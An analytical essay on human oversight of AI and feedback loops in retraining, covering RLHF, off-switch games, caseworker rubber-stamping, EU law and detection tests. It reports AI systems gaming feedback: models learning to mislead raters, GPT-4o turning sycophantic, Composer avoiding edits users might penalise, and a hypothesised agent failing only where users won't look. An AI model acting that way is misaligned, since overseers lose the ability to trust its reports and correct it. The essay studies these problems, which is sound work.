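When raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, training favours whatever persuades them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They approve 62% of answers overall, and 87% of the approved answers are right. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them, the overall approval rate rises to 82%. The model is still right only 60% of the time, and the share of approved answers that are right falls to 66%.

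Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can learn to mislead people through RLHF itself, a result that Wu cites as one reason for caution about the method. Since then, GPT-4o and Composer have both learned behaviour that earned reward without serving users. GPT-4o became more agreeable, and Composer avoided situations in which users could penalise it. Neither case directly repeats the 2024 result, because the companies' accounts don't establish that either model became better at making wrong answers look right.

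The remedies also differ. More attentive raters would defer less, but an attentive rater who lacks the knowledge to spot a convincing mistake will still reward it. That rater needs more evidence or expertise, which assistance can provide. This is the main reason to keep assisted rating even though some forms of it make people defer.

### Feedback that the model can change

RLHF normally treats human feedback as outside the model's influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) criticises this assumption and cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2024) on reward functions that a system can influence.

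In a hypothetical example, a user rates careful answers 7 out of 10 and quick ones 5. After ten quick answers, she gets used to them and starts rating them 9. Over 30 answers, a model that always answers carefully earns 30 × 7 = 210 points, while one that always answers quickly earns 10 × 5 + 20 × 9 = 230. A developer who adds up the ratings will prefer the quick model, even though it would earn only 30 × 5 = 150 by the user's original standards.

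When a model changes a person's standards, it is unclear whether to judge the model by the old standards or the new ones. Using only the old ones would penalise a tutor whose pupil learns to appreciate harder books, while using only the new ones would reward a model for lowering a person's expectations. Training that scores each answer separately gives the model no direct credit for changing later ratings, which reduces its incentive to change them. But the developer still collects those later ratings and may train the next model on them.

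Qiu and colleagues extend the problem from one user's tastes to a population's beliefs. Their *lock-in hypothesis* is that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and learn them again, until the population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. The people make their own noisy measurements and also consult the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's answer already contains their own opinion, so they count it twice. Beliefs fail to converge on the truth when

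(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough to make the recirculated evidence grow exponentially. New measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence each round, so early errors soon outweigh them.

The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly true as false, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. If the first measurements of 100 people had independent errors, their average would be about ten times as precise as one person's, and the population could lock in very close to the truth. The result is more worrying when people start with a shared mistake. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may trust each opinion less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI training that doesn't rely on people can move beliefs away from lock-in.

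They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and told them to consult an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four political and social topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But the same model played both the people and the authority, and its instructions set how much the simulated people trusted the authority. The convergence may therefore reflect how the model responds to these instructions more than how real people would behave.

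The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models on a separate website over about a year. After filtering, Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model.

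In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of diversity. Only two of these estimates were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Even a reliable drop at those dates would not prove that beliefs were circulating between people and models. A new version may differ in its abilities, style and refusals, any of which could change what people ask about. People may also ask about a narrower range of subjects without narrowing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which the companies that run chatbots are best placed to carry out.

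## When is human authority over the system real?

Human authority over a system is *substantive* if a different human judgement would have changed the decision or the later model. These need separate tests because a person can have authority over one but not the other.

A caseworker's authority over a decision is substantive if, given the same claim and recommendation, she would have recorded a different decision had she judged the claim differently. This is true in a share 1 − a of cases, since a is the share in which she records the recommendation whatever she thinks. A caseworker who reads every file and agrees with every recommendation still has full authority, because she would have refused if she had disagreed.

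Authority over the next model is harder to test on a single claim, because one label among thousands rarely changes a model. A better test is whether the next model would have made different recommendations for a whole type of claim if the caseworkers had judged all claims of that type differently.

### A careful caseworker with no influence

Suppose the benefits office has 20 caseworkers, and each handles 50 shared-flat claims before the system is next retrained. The system wrongly recommends flagging all of them. Nineteen caseworkers follow the recommendation without checking. The twentieth reads her files and lets all 50 claims through, so her claimants avoid a needless investigation.

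The office now has 950 claims labeled "flag" and 50 labeled "let through". If its model follows the majority, the next version will recommend flagging all 1,000. It would have done the same if she had flagged hers too, so her complete authority over her own decisions gives her no authority over the model.

This problem can affect the whole group, not just one person among twenty. Copied recommendations alone make up a fraction a of the labels, where a is the adoption rate. If adoption is above 50%, a model that follows the majority will therefore keep its recommendation whatever the caseworkers think. At 60% adoption, they still decide 40% of these claims for themselves, but no change in their opinions could alter the next model. If the model instead reproduces the proportions in the labels, they keep 40% of their influence over it.

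A developer could also remove that influence by accident. Overrides appear in the data as rare labels that contradict a confident model, so they look like mistakes, and a developer may delete them when cleaning the data.

Some people have authority over the next model but not over the current decision. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-down can't change the answer she received, but her rating may help change later ones.

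### What a veto is worth

The power to change a decision is useful only if the person uses it well. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple way to measure the value of this power. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it.

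Take an invented action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person approves good actions with probability g and bad ones with probability b, the average value is

0.8 × 10 × g − 0.2 × 20 × b = 8g − 4b.

| Who reviews the action | Approves if good | Approves if bad | Average value |
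|---|---|---|---|
| A well-informed person | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| An operator who is right 85% of the time unaided | 85% | 15% | 6.2 |
| The same operator, copying 90% of recommendations | 98.5% | 91.5% | 4.2 |
| A person who always approves | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| A person who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |

A well-informed operator with a veto doubles the value of the action, while one who copies nine in ten of the system's recommendations adds almost nothing. An operator who decides by coin toss does harm, because good actions are common here and she blocks half of them.

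In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person who knows what she wants. But if her choice has nothing to do with whether the action is good, deferring is never better than the robot's best option on its own. For example, they wouldn't give a toddler an off switch in a self-driving car. The paper models human error in one particular way, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of error.

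The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and proves that if the person has no relevant information beyond what the system has, the system can do as well as possible without ever deferring. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Code for the older version does little harm on the newer one, but code for the newer version crashes the older one. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking and asks only about code for the newer version, the average payoff is 1.75. Being asked about everything is therefore not always best for the person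 in charge, at least when the system can't tell her what it knows.

In the benefits office, then, a caseworker's veto is valuable largely because she has information the system lacks. If she gradually comes to assess claims the way the system does, her veto loses value, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

Both papers study a single decision, so they leave out retraining. But the robot in the original game treats the person's choice as evidence, and its incentive to wait for her weakens as it becomes more certain. Suppose its designers assume she is well informed, but she approves everything. After one approval, the robot should still think the action has an 80% chance of being good, but it will conclude that the action is certainly good. If it carried this confidence over to similar actions, it would have no reason to ask about them again, and she would lose her veto over them.

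### Oversight that protects the system

Critics of human oversight mostly accept that people could in principle correct a system, but doubt that they do so in practice. They also worry about what organisations can do without being held accountable while systems go uncorrected.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect the algorithms to predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

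Some of Green's evidence concerns people who do use their authority. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges had substantive authority, but a system that learned from their overrides would have learned their bias. Human authority over the next model is therefore desirable only if the people who hold it judge well.

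Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise systems that agencies should not use at all. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of a new arrest, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may never change a sentence. The court in effect applied the counterfactual test to the tool instead of the judge, and accepted the tool partly because the score had not changed the sentence.

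The evidence on overrides is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors, and adoption varied widely between experiments. But the objection about legitimacy doesn't depend on how often people catch mistakes. Someone who thinks the police should not use facial recognition would still object if reviewers caught every mistake.

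*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they mistakenly thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed them directly how much cooling water the steam generator held, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The operators had the power to change the outcome, but they made it worse because they lacked the information they needed to intervene well.

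Elish also applies the idea to self-driving cars, and opens the article with the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. She alone faced criminal liability. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and a more attentive driver might have braked in time, so her authority was not wholly nominal. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without giving her anything to do, and Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel without touching it. An organisation that designs a job this way should expect lapses of attention and shares responsibility for them.

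When an office retrains its system on caseworkers' decisions, the caseworker's name on each decision can shield the next system from blame as well as the present one. If an auditor finds that a new model wrongly flags shared-flat claims, its developers can reply that it learnt to do so from human decisions.

**Regulating the person or the whole arrangement.** Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A human-machine system has weaknesses of its own, so they want lawmakers to regulate the whole system and to decide first what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take responsibility, respect the dignity of those affected, or just slow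 decisions down.

Only some of these purposes require power over the outcome. A claimant may value an explanation from a human even if that person can't change the decision. Crootof and colleagues also find it misleading to define a human in the loop as someone involved in one particular decision, as regulators tend to do. This definition leaves out the caseworker's role as a source of training data.

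Chiodo and colleagues try to make such differences exact. They treat the system as a program that consults a person, and call a question to the person a "real query" if her answer could lead to more than one output. A stop button doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring.** There are no real queries. A route planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
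- **Endpoint action.** There is one real query, at the end. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction.** There are several real queries, perhaps without limit. The driver wants to visit her sister, the planner asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train.

They recommend involved interaction where possible, because the person can catch a problem before it reaches the output. The drawback is that nobody may be able to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake.

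A caseworker who copies every recommendation fails the test in this section, which varies her judgement instead of her click, because her judgement doesn't affect what she clicks. She still seems to be an example of endpoint action, since choosing "flag" instead of "let through", or the reverse, would have produced a different result. Longer exchanges would not necessarily help, because each round gives her and the system another chance to influence each other, and the formalism can't be used to determine whose influence is stronger.

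### Agents and the user who approves them

AI agents make these problems worse because one approval can cover many actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who can reject the plan may still have no authority over a step it didn't mention.

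Their paper also describes a feedback loop that starts when a tired user approves whatever reads fluently. If developers count such approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve. An agent that could predict what its user won't inspect might even fail only there. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it, but Composer's tendency to avoid edits that users might penalise suggests that it is plausible.

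They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

Few people now propose that users should approve every action an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as impossible for long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with looser requirements for agents that prove reliable. Loosening them seems sensible if reliability is judged by checking what the agents did. If it is judged by users' approvals, an agent could be given more freedom because its users had stopped reading what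 they approved. This would be a feedback loop even if nobody retrained the agent, because the approvals would change its permissions.

### Three replies to the critics

**High agreement may mean that the system is good**, so a rule based on agreement rates can easily pick out the wrong office. Suppose that in one office the system is right in 98% of cases, and caseworkers read every file and never make a mistake. They agree with the system 98% of the time, and every decision depends on their judgement. In the illustration used earlier, where the system is right in 80% of cases and operators copy 90% of its recommendations, agreement is slightly lower, at 97.1%, so a regulator who looked only at agreement would be slightly more suspicious of the first office.

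Green reports that under European and British data protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but a target for lower agreement would encourage caseworkers to override good recommendations, and those overrides would then go into the training data.

**Deference can be rational.** An operator who has less information than the system, and none that it lacks, should usually follow its recommendations. Green similarly would rely mainly on the algorithm where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

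But this argument supports automating the decision openly. It doesn't justify recording the result as a caseworker's judgement, which misleads the claimant about who decided and the developer about where the label came from. A caseworker can also defer to the system without giving up authority. She may decide to follow it on a certain type of claim because appeals have shown that it is nearly always right, and stop if later appeals show otherwise. Her judgement then governs the policy, though not each claim, provided someone tells her how the appeals turn out.

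**Authority may lie in choosing and withdrawing the system.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. People in the loop tend to rubber-stamp decisions when there are many cases, and people over the loop discover harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the two kinds of oversight according to what is at stake.

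Managers who can withdraw a system may have more authority over it than any caseworker. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts, but it could still withdraw the update for every user.

A feedback loop distorts the evidence managers rely on. Suppose the head of the benefits office would withdraw any model that is right less than 90% of the time, judged against the caseworkers' labels. In the earlier illustration, a model that is actually right in 80% of cases scores 97.1%, and with the same caseworkers, one that is right in 95% of cases would score 98.2%. The head would keep both and could barely tell them apart. A manager in this position has a real veto but sees no reason to use it, like the nuclear operators with their misleading tank. The threat of withdrawal is also weaker once the staff have forgotten how to do the work alone.

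Green would shift more of the control to before a system is adopted. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. Green would also require agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the system. In an office with a feedback loop, that matters at least as much, because evidence gathered before adoption can't show what years of retraining will do.

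### What the law reaches

Most of the relevant law concerns the single decision. The main provisions in the EU and the UK are these:

| Provision | What it requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision about a person based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions | The single decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | The single decision |
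| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee while they are in use | Decisions made with the current system |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Measures against feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn | Later models |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green points out that, read literally, this wording would let an organisation escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. European guidance from 2018 tries to prevent this by requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

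In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders decided whether to grant loans, so the agency could argue that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues see this as a case where a person seemed to make the final choice but did only what a machine could have done.

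The judgment is close to the first test in this section because it is based on what determined the formal decision, not just on the decision itself. In the benefits office, a caseworker's click would not be enough to show that a human had decided. But the judgment does not cover the data used to calculate the next score.

The UK's 2025 Act writes the same idea into the rule itself by counting a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The UK regulator's 2020 guidance already said that rubber-stamping a recommendation does not exempt a decision from the restrictions, and that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the other relevant information. A caseworker who follows this guidance has substantive authority over her decisions but, as the twentieth caseworker shows, may still have none over the next model.

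The same goes for a claimant's right to ask for human review. Suppose 100 people with wrongly flagged shared-flat claims obtain a review and win, and the office corrects their labels. Of the original 950 "flag" labels, 850 remain, and a model that follows the majority will still flag the next 1,000 claims. Each later claimant would have to ask for a review, and Green notes that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so.

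Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret, disregard and override their output, and can stay aware of automation bias. It is unusual in mentioning this bias explicitly. But awareness is a modest safeguard, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. The article also applies to the system while it is in use, and does not require overrides to affect later versions.

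Article 15(4), the provision that names feedback loops, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain. A system that updates itself from caseworkers' decisions would clearly fall under this provision. The benefits office is a harder case because it trains a new version every few months, and a lawyer could argue that each version is a separate system that doesn't learn while in use.

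Article 10 of the same Act may fill the gap. It requires developers to examine training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This requirement covers the data for each new version, whether or not the old one was still learning. But neither article gives operators a right to influence the next model. A developer could comply by removing the biased labels, without finding out whether the caseworkers' own judgement would have been better.

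These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An office that retrains its system twice a year could retrain it twice more before the earlier date.

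## How can the loop be detected and broken?

The AI Act requires developers of some high-risk systems to address feedback loops, but an office first has to discover that it has one. The override rate is the easiest figure to watch, though a low rate could mean either that the system is good or that caseworkers are passively accepting its recommendations.

The office cannot tell from the override rate alone how often caseworkers copy the system or how often they would flag a claim unaided. When the system recommends a flag, the share of overrides is (1 − a) × (1 − h), where a is the share of recommendations that caseworkers copy and h is the share of caseworkers who would flag the claim unaided. An 8% override rate on shared-flat claims could mean that caseworkers copy 90% of recommendations and 20% would flag such claims unaided, that they copy half and 84% would, or that they copy none and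 92% would.

The override rate also mixes good overrides with bad ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that airport security researchers sort a screener's decisions into four outcomes, by whether the bag contains a threat and whether the screener reports one. A caseworker can likewise accept a right recommendation, accept a wrong one, override a right one or override a wrong one. The override rate adds the last two together, so it doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes.

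### Three tests

**Withholding the recommendation.** The office hides the recommendation from caseworkers on a random sample of claims, while the system still computes and stores it. The share of these claims that caseworkers flag is an estimate of h, which the office has not known since the system arrived. The office can then use h to calculate a = (agreement rate − h) / (1 − h). If it withholds the recommendation on 5% of 10,000 shared-flat claims, the estimate of h should be within about 3.5 percentage points of the truth, and the estimate of a within about one.

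Experimenters compare decisions made with and without AI advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) scored people who had no AI advice as if they had seen it, to find out how often they would have agreed with wrong recommendations anyway. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical-care doctors who saw AI advice with doctors who didn't. It counted treatments close to the AI's suggestion separately from exact matches, so it could detect influence even when doctors didn't copy the suggestion. In a trial described in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 doctors each worked on two cases without AI tools and four with access to them, so the researchers could compare each doctor's decisions under both conditions.

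Large organisations can also do this with a system already in use. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter showed one group of users posts in reverse chronological order and another group its personalised timeline. The comparison revealed how much the personalised timeline amplified political messages.

Withholding the recommendation measures its whole effect on decisions, so a caseworker who rechecks a file because of the recommendation and finds something she had missed counts the same as one who copies it. Caseworkers can also see that the recommendation is missing and may take more care than usual.

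The office can plant known errors by taking claims whose right answer it already knows, perhaps from appeals, and showing caseworkers a wrong recommendation. The share they override is the catch rate. If caseworkers copy 90% of recommendations and judge the rest for themselves, and would reject 85% of the planted errors unaided, they catch 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5%. With 200 planted errors, the estimate should be within about 4 points of the true rate.

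A low catch rate could mean that caseworkers copy the recommendation or that they can't recognise the error. To find out which, the office can give the same claims to other caseworkers without a recommendation. If those caseworkers get 85% right, dividing the 8.5% catch rate by 85% gives 0.1, which is 1 − a.

Airports have long used planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' real bags. Screeners find out afterwards whether they caught the fake threat. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to take remedial training and pass a test before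 they resume work. The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%.

That figure may overstate how well screeners find real threats, because they can recognise some of the fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to look for flaws in the images may search less carefully for weapons.

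A benefits office that tested its staff by planting only easy errors in claims, such as typing errors, would overestimate how well they catch mistakes. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught misspelt numbers far more often than breaches of the definition rules. The office would also have to correct each planted error before anyone acted on the claim, and keep the claim out of the training data.

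In a blind second review, a second caseworker judges the claim without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The first caseworker still sees the recommendation, so no claimant loses the benefit of the system's advice, and the office learns which claims an unaided colleague would have decided differently. The office should choose the claims at random, because reviewing only overrides would miss the decisions that followed the recommendation, which is where the copying occurs.

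Some disagreement is normal, since even the unassisted operators in the earlier illustration would disagree about a quarter of the time. If the office wants to estimate h, the reviewers should come from the same staff. Specialists would provide better labels, but their labels would not show what the caseworkers would have done alone. Using a language model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but Thomas and colleagues warn that it can lead to circular validation, in which models confirm one another's answers.

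The table applies the tests to two offices with the same override rate. The passive office has a = 0.9 and h = 0.2, and the careful office has a = 0 and h = 0.92. In both, caseworkers would reject 85% of the planted errors unaided.

| | Passive office | Careful office |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that caseworkers override | 8% | 8% |
| Claims they flag when the recommendation is withheld | 20% | 92% |
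| Planted errors they catch | 8.5% | 85% |
| Recorded flags that a blind reviewer would reject | 80% | 8% |

### Judging before seeing the advice

An office can also ask caseworkers to record a judgement on every claim before the system shows its recommendation. It then has an unassisted label for each claim and can see when a caseworker changes their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this method to examine 206 trials in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. People who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. If the office also recorded confidence, it would have a record of the weak doubts that caseworkers abandon when they see the recommendation.

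If people don't record an answer before seeing the system's recommendation, much of the information about their own judgment is lost. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final estimates, whether it helped or harmed them, and that the advice influenced them more under time pressure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then revised it. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about 35% of the weight in the final one.

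The evidence that judging before seeing the AI's advice improves the final decision is mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that also used the AI model to help radiologists label new training data. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their answers. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this independence also led them to reject some correct advice. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful.

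Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments in which judging before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved accuracy, made no difference, or reduced reliance on wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a more recent randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its output before or after forming an opinion. The heart-sounds trial found no sign that judging first helped.

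Yet the first answers in that trial kept their accuracy as the AI got worse, so a developer who trained on them would have avoided much of the damage to the final answers. Judging first can therefore improve the training labels even if it doesn't help the patient or claimant.

People can also change their answers on a second look without any advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians assessed patients' voices and then reviewed their answers with an AI's assessment. The share of precancerous or malignant cases they caught rose from 54% to 75%, but the paper calls for a comparison with clinicians who review their answers unaided. An office that attributes every change to the recommendation likewise can't separate the recommendation's effect from that of a second look.

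The method could also fail if busy caseworkers enter anything as a first answer because they know the recommendation is coming. Recording a judgement first removes the influence of the current recommendation, but earlier recommendations may already have moved caseworkers' judgement towards the system's view, as happened to participants in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment.

### Keeping unassisted labels apart

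The 5% of claims without a recommendation can also supply training data, but the office would waste most of their value by mixing them with the rest. Let w be the share of all labels that are unassisted. While the system recommends flagging every shared-flat claim, the share of labels that say "flag" is

w × h + (1 − w) × (a + (1 − a) × h).

With a = 0.9 and h = 0.2, this equals 0.92 − 0.72w. At w = 5%, 88% of the labels are still "flag", so a model that follows the majority keeps recommending it. The wrong recommendation disappears only when w exceeds 0.42/0.72, or 58%. To get the same result with a 5% sample in a mixed pool, the office would have to count each unassisted label about 27 times.

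If the office keeps the sample separate, the 500 unassisted labels give an estimate for h of about 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. The office can see at once that most caseworkers would let these claims through, and it can correct the model in the next round, however much caseworkers copy the model's recommendations.

Pooling helps more if the model follows the proportions. A 5% sample then lowers the effective adoption rate from 0.9 to 0.855, so the gap halves in 4.4 rounds instead of 6.6. Using the sample separately is still much faster.

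Withholding recommendations works less well for rare types of claims. A type with only 200 claims would supply ten unassisted labels, so the estimate of h could easily be wrong by 25 points. An office could withhold recommendations more often for rare types, or use the sample to check the old labels instead of training a model on it.

How large the sample should be depends on what each unassisted case costs. Medical statisticians call such a sample a *hold-out set*, and Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, choose its size n by minimising

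total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where N is the number of patients, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients. A larger sample makes the next model better but leaves more people without the current one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors can use a risk score to decide who should take it. If developers retrained the score on all pregnancies, aspirin would have prevented some of the cases the old score predicted, and the new score would underestimate the risk for similar women. Using published figures and simulated data, they estimate that the best hold-out set for 400,000 pregnancies has about 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, with almost the same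 expected number of cases. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases rises faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

They acknowledge that doctors might learn how the score behaves and apply this to women without a score, but they think developers can treat this as another gradual change in medical practice. That is reasonable when the label is a measured outcome such as pre-eclampsia, but less reassuring in the benefits office, where the label is the caseworker's opinion and the learning changes it.

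One suggested remedy is to have a few caseworkers handle only held-out cases, so that they never see recommendations and can be compared with their colleagues. If they flag 20% of shared-flat claims and their colleagues flag 36% of such claims when the recommendation is withheld, the system has probably changed the colleagues' judgement. But the two groups must be similar to begin with, and the office can't fully separate them because they talk to each other.

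### Recording what the operator saw

These comparisons are impossible if the office stores only the final decision. Pedreschi and colleagues find that most data on recommender systems record what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and that outsiders rarely know how often a platform retrains. They want researchers to have records of recommendations, people's responses and the retraining that follows.

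For each claim, the benefits office could store:

- the model version, its recommendation and any confidence score or explanation on the screen
- whether the caseworker saw these before giving a first answer
- the first answer, the final answer and who gave them
- whether the claim was a test, and the probability with which the office selected it

Storage is cheap, but the office has to start keeping records early because it can't reconstruct later what a caseworker saw. For labels that need interpretation, Thomas and colleagues also ask developers to report the annotators' expertise, how the labelling rules developed and how the team resolved disagreements. A label that two people settled by discussion is different from one they agreed on independently.

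For translation software, watermarking is a partial alternative. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers put a hidden mark in their system's translations so that they could avoid training on them later. But a caseworker's "flag" is a single choice with no room for a watermark, so only the record of what was on the screen can identify it as a possible copy of the system's recommendation.

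Even a complete log won't capture everything that influenced a decision. It may show that a caseworker had a file open for ten minutes, but not whether she read it, and it won't show that she asked a chatbot on her phone. Caseworkers may also resent detailed monitoring, or respond to it by leaving files open.

### Weighting approvals and overrides

Once the office knows roughly how often people copy the system's recommendations, it can stop treating every label as equally reliable. In the earlier illustration, where the system is right in 80% of cases, a recommendation has an 81% chance of being right if a person approves it and a 41% chance if a person overrides it. A developer can train the model on these probabilities instead of treating each approval or override as certainly correct.

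For a type of claim that the system always recommends flagging, the office can estimate h directly from the overrides:

h = 1 − override rate / (1 − a).

With an override rate of 8% and a = 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.08/0.1 = 20%, the right answer. But the result is very sensitive to a. An office that estimated adoption at 0.84 instead of 0.9 would conclude that half of its caseworkers favoured a flag. The correction therefore depends on accurate tests of adoption, which the office would have to repeat as adoption changed. The correction also fails if people copy the system more on some claims of this type than on others.

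Training only on overrides would exclude copied decisions, but it would also exclude every case where a caseworker independently agreed, because an override contradicts the recommendation by definition. Suppose the system rightly recommends flagging 1,000 claims of another type. Caseworkers copy half of the recommendations and judge the other 500 claims themselves, flagging 95% of them. They override only 25 flags, all mistakenly. A model trained on those overrides would see 25 examples, all labelled "let through", and learn the opposite of a correct rule. The office needs to know how often caseworkers independently agreed, and only the other 975 claims contain any of that information. The model would also never learn about errors that nobody notices, because they produce no overrides.

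### Randomising recommendations

A developer can also vary the recommendation at random and correct for it afterwards. If some caseworkers see "flag" on a shared-flat claim and others see "let through", the shares who record a flag are

with "flag" on the screen: a + (1 − a) × h = 92%,

with "let through" on the screen: (1 − a) × h = 2%.

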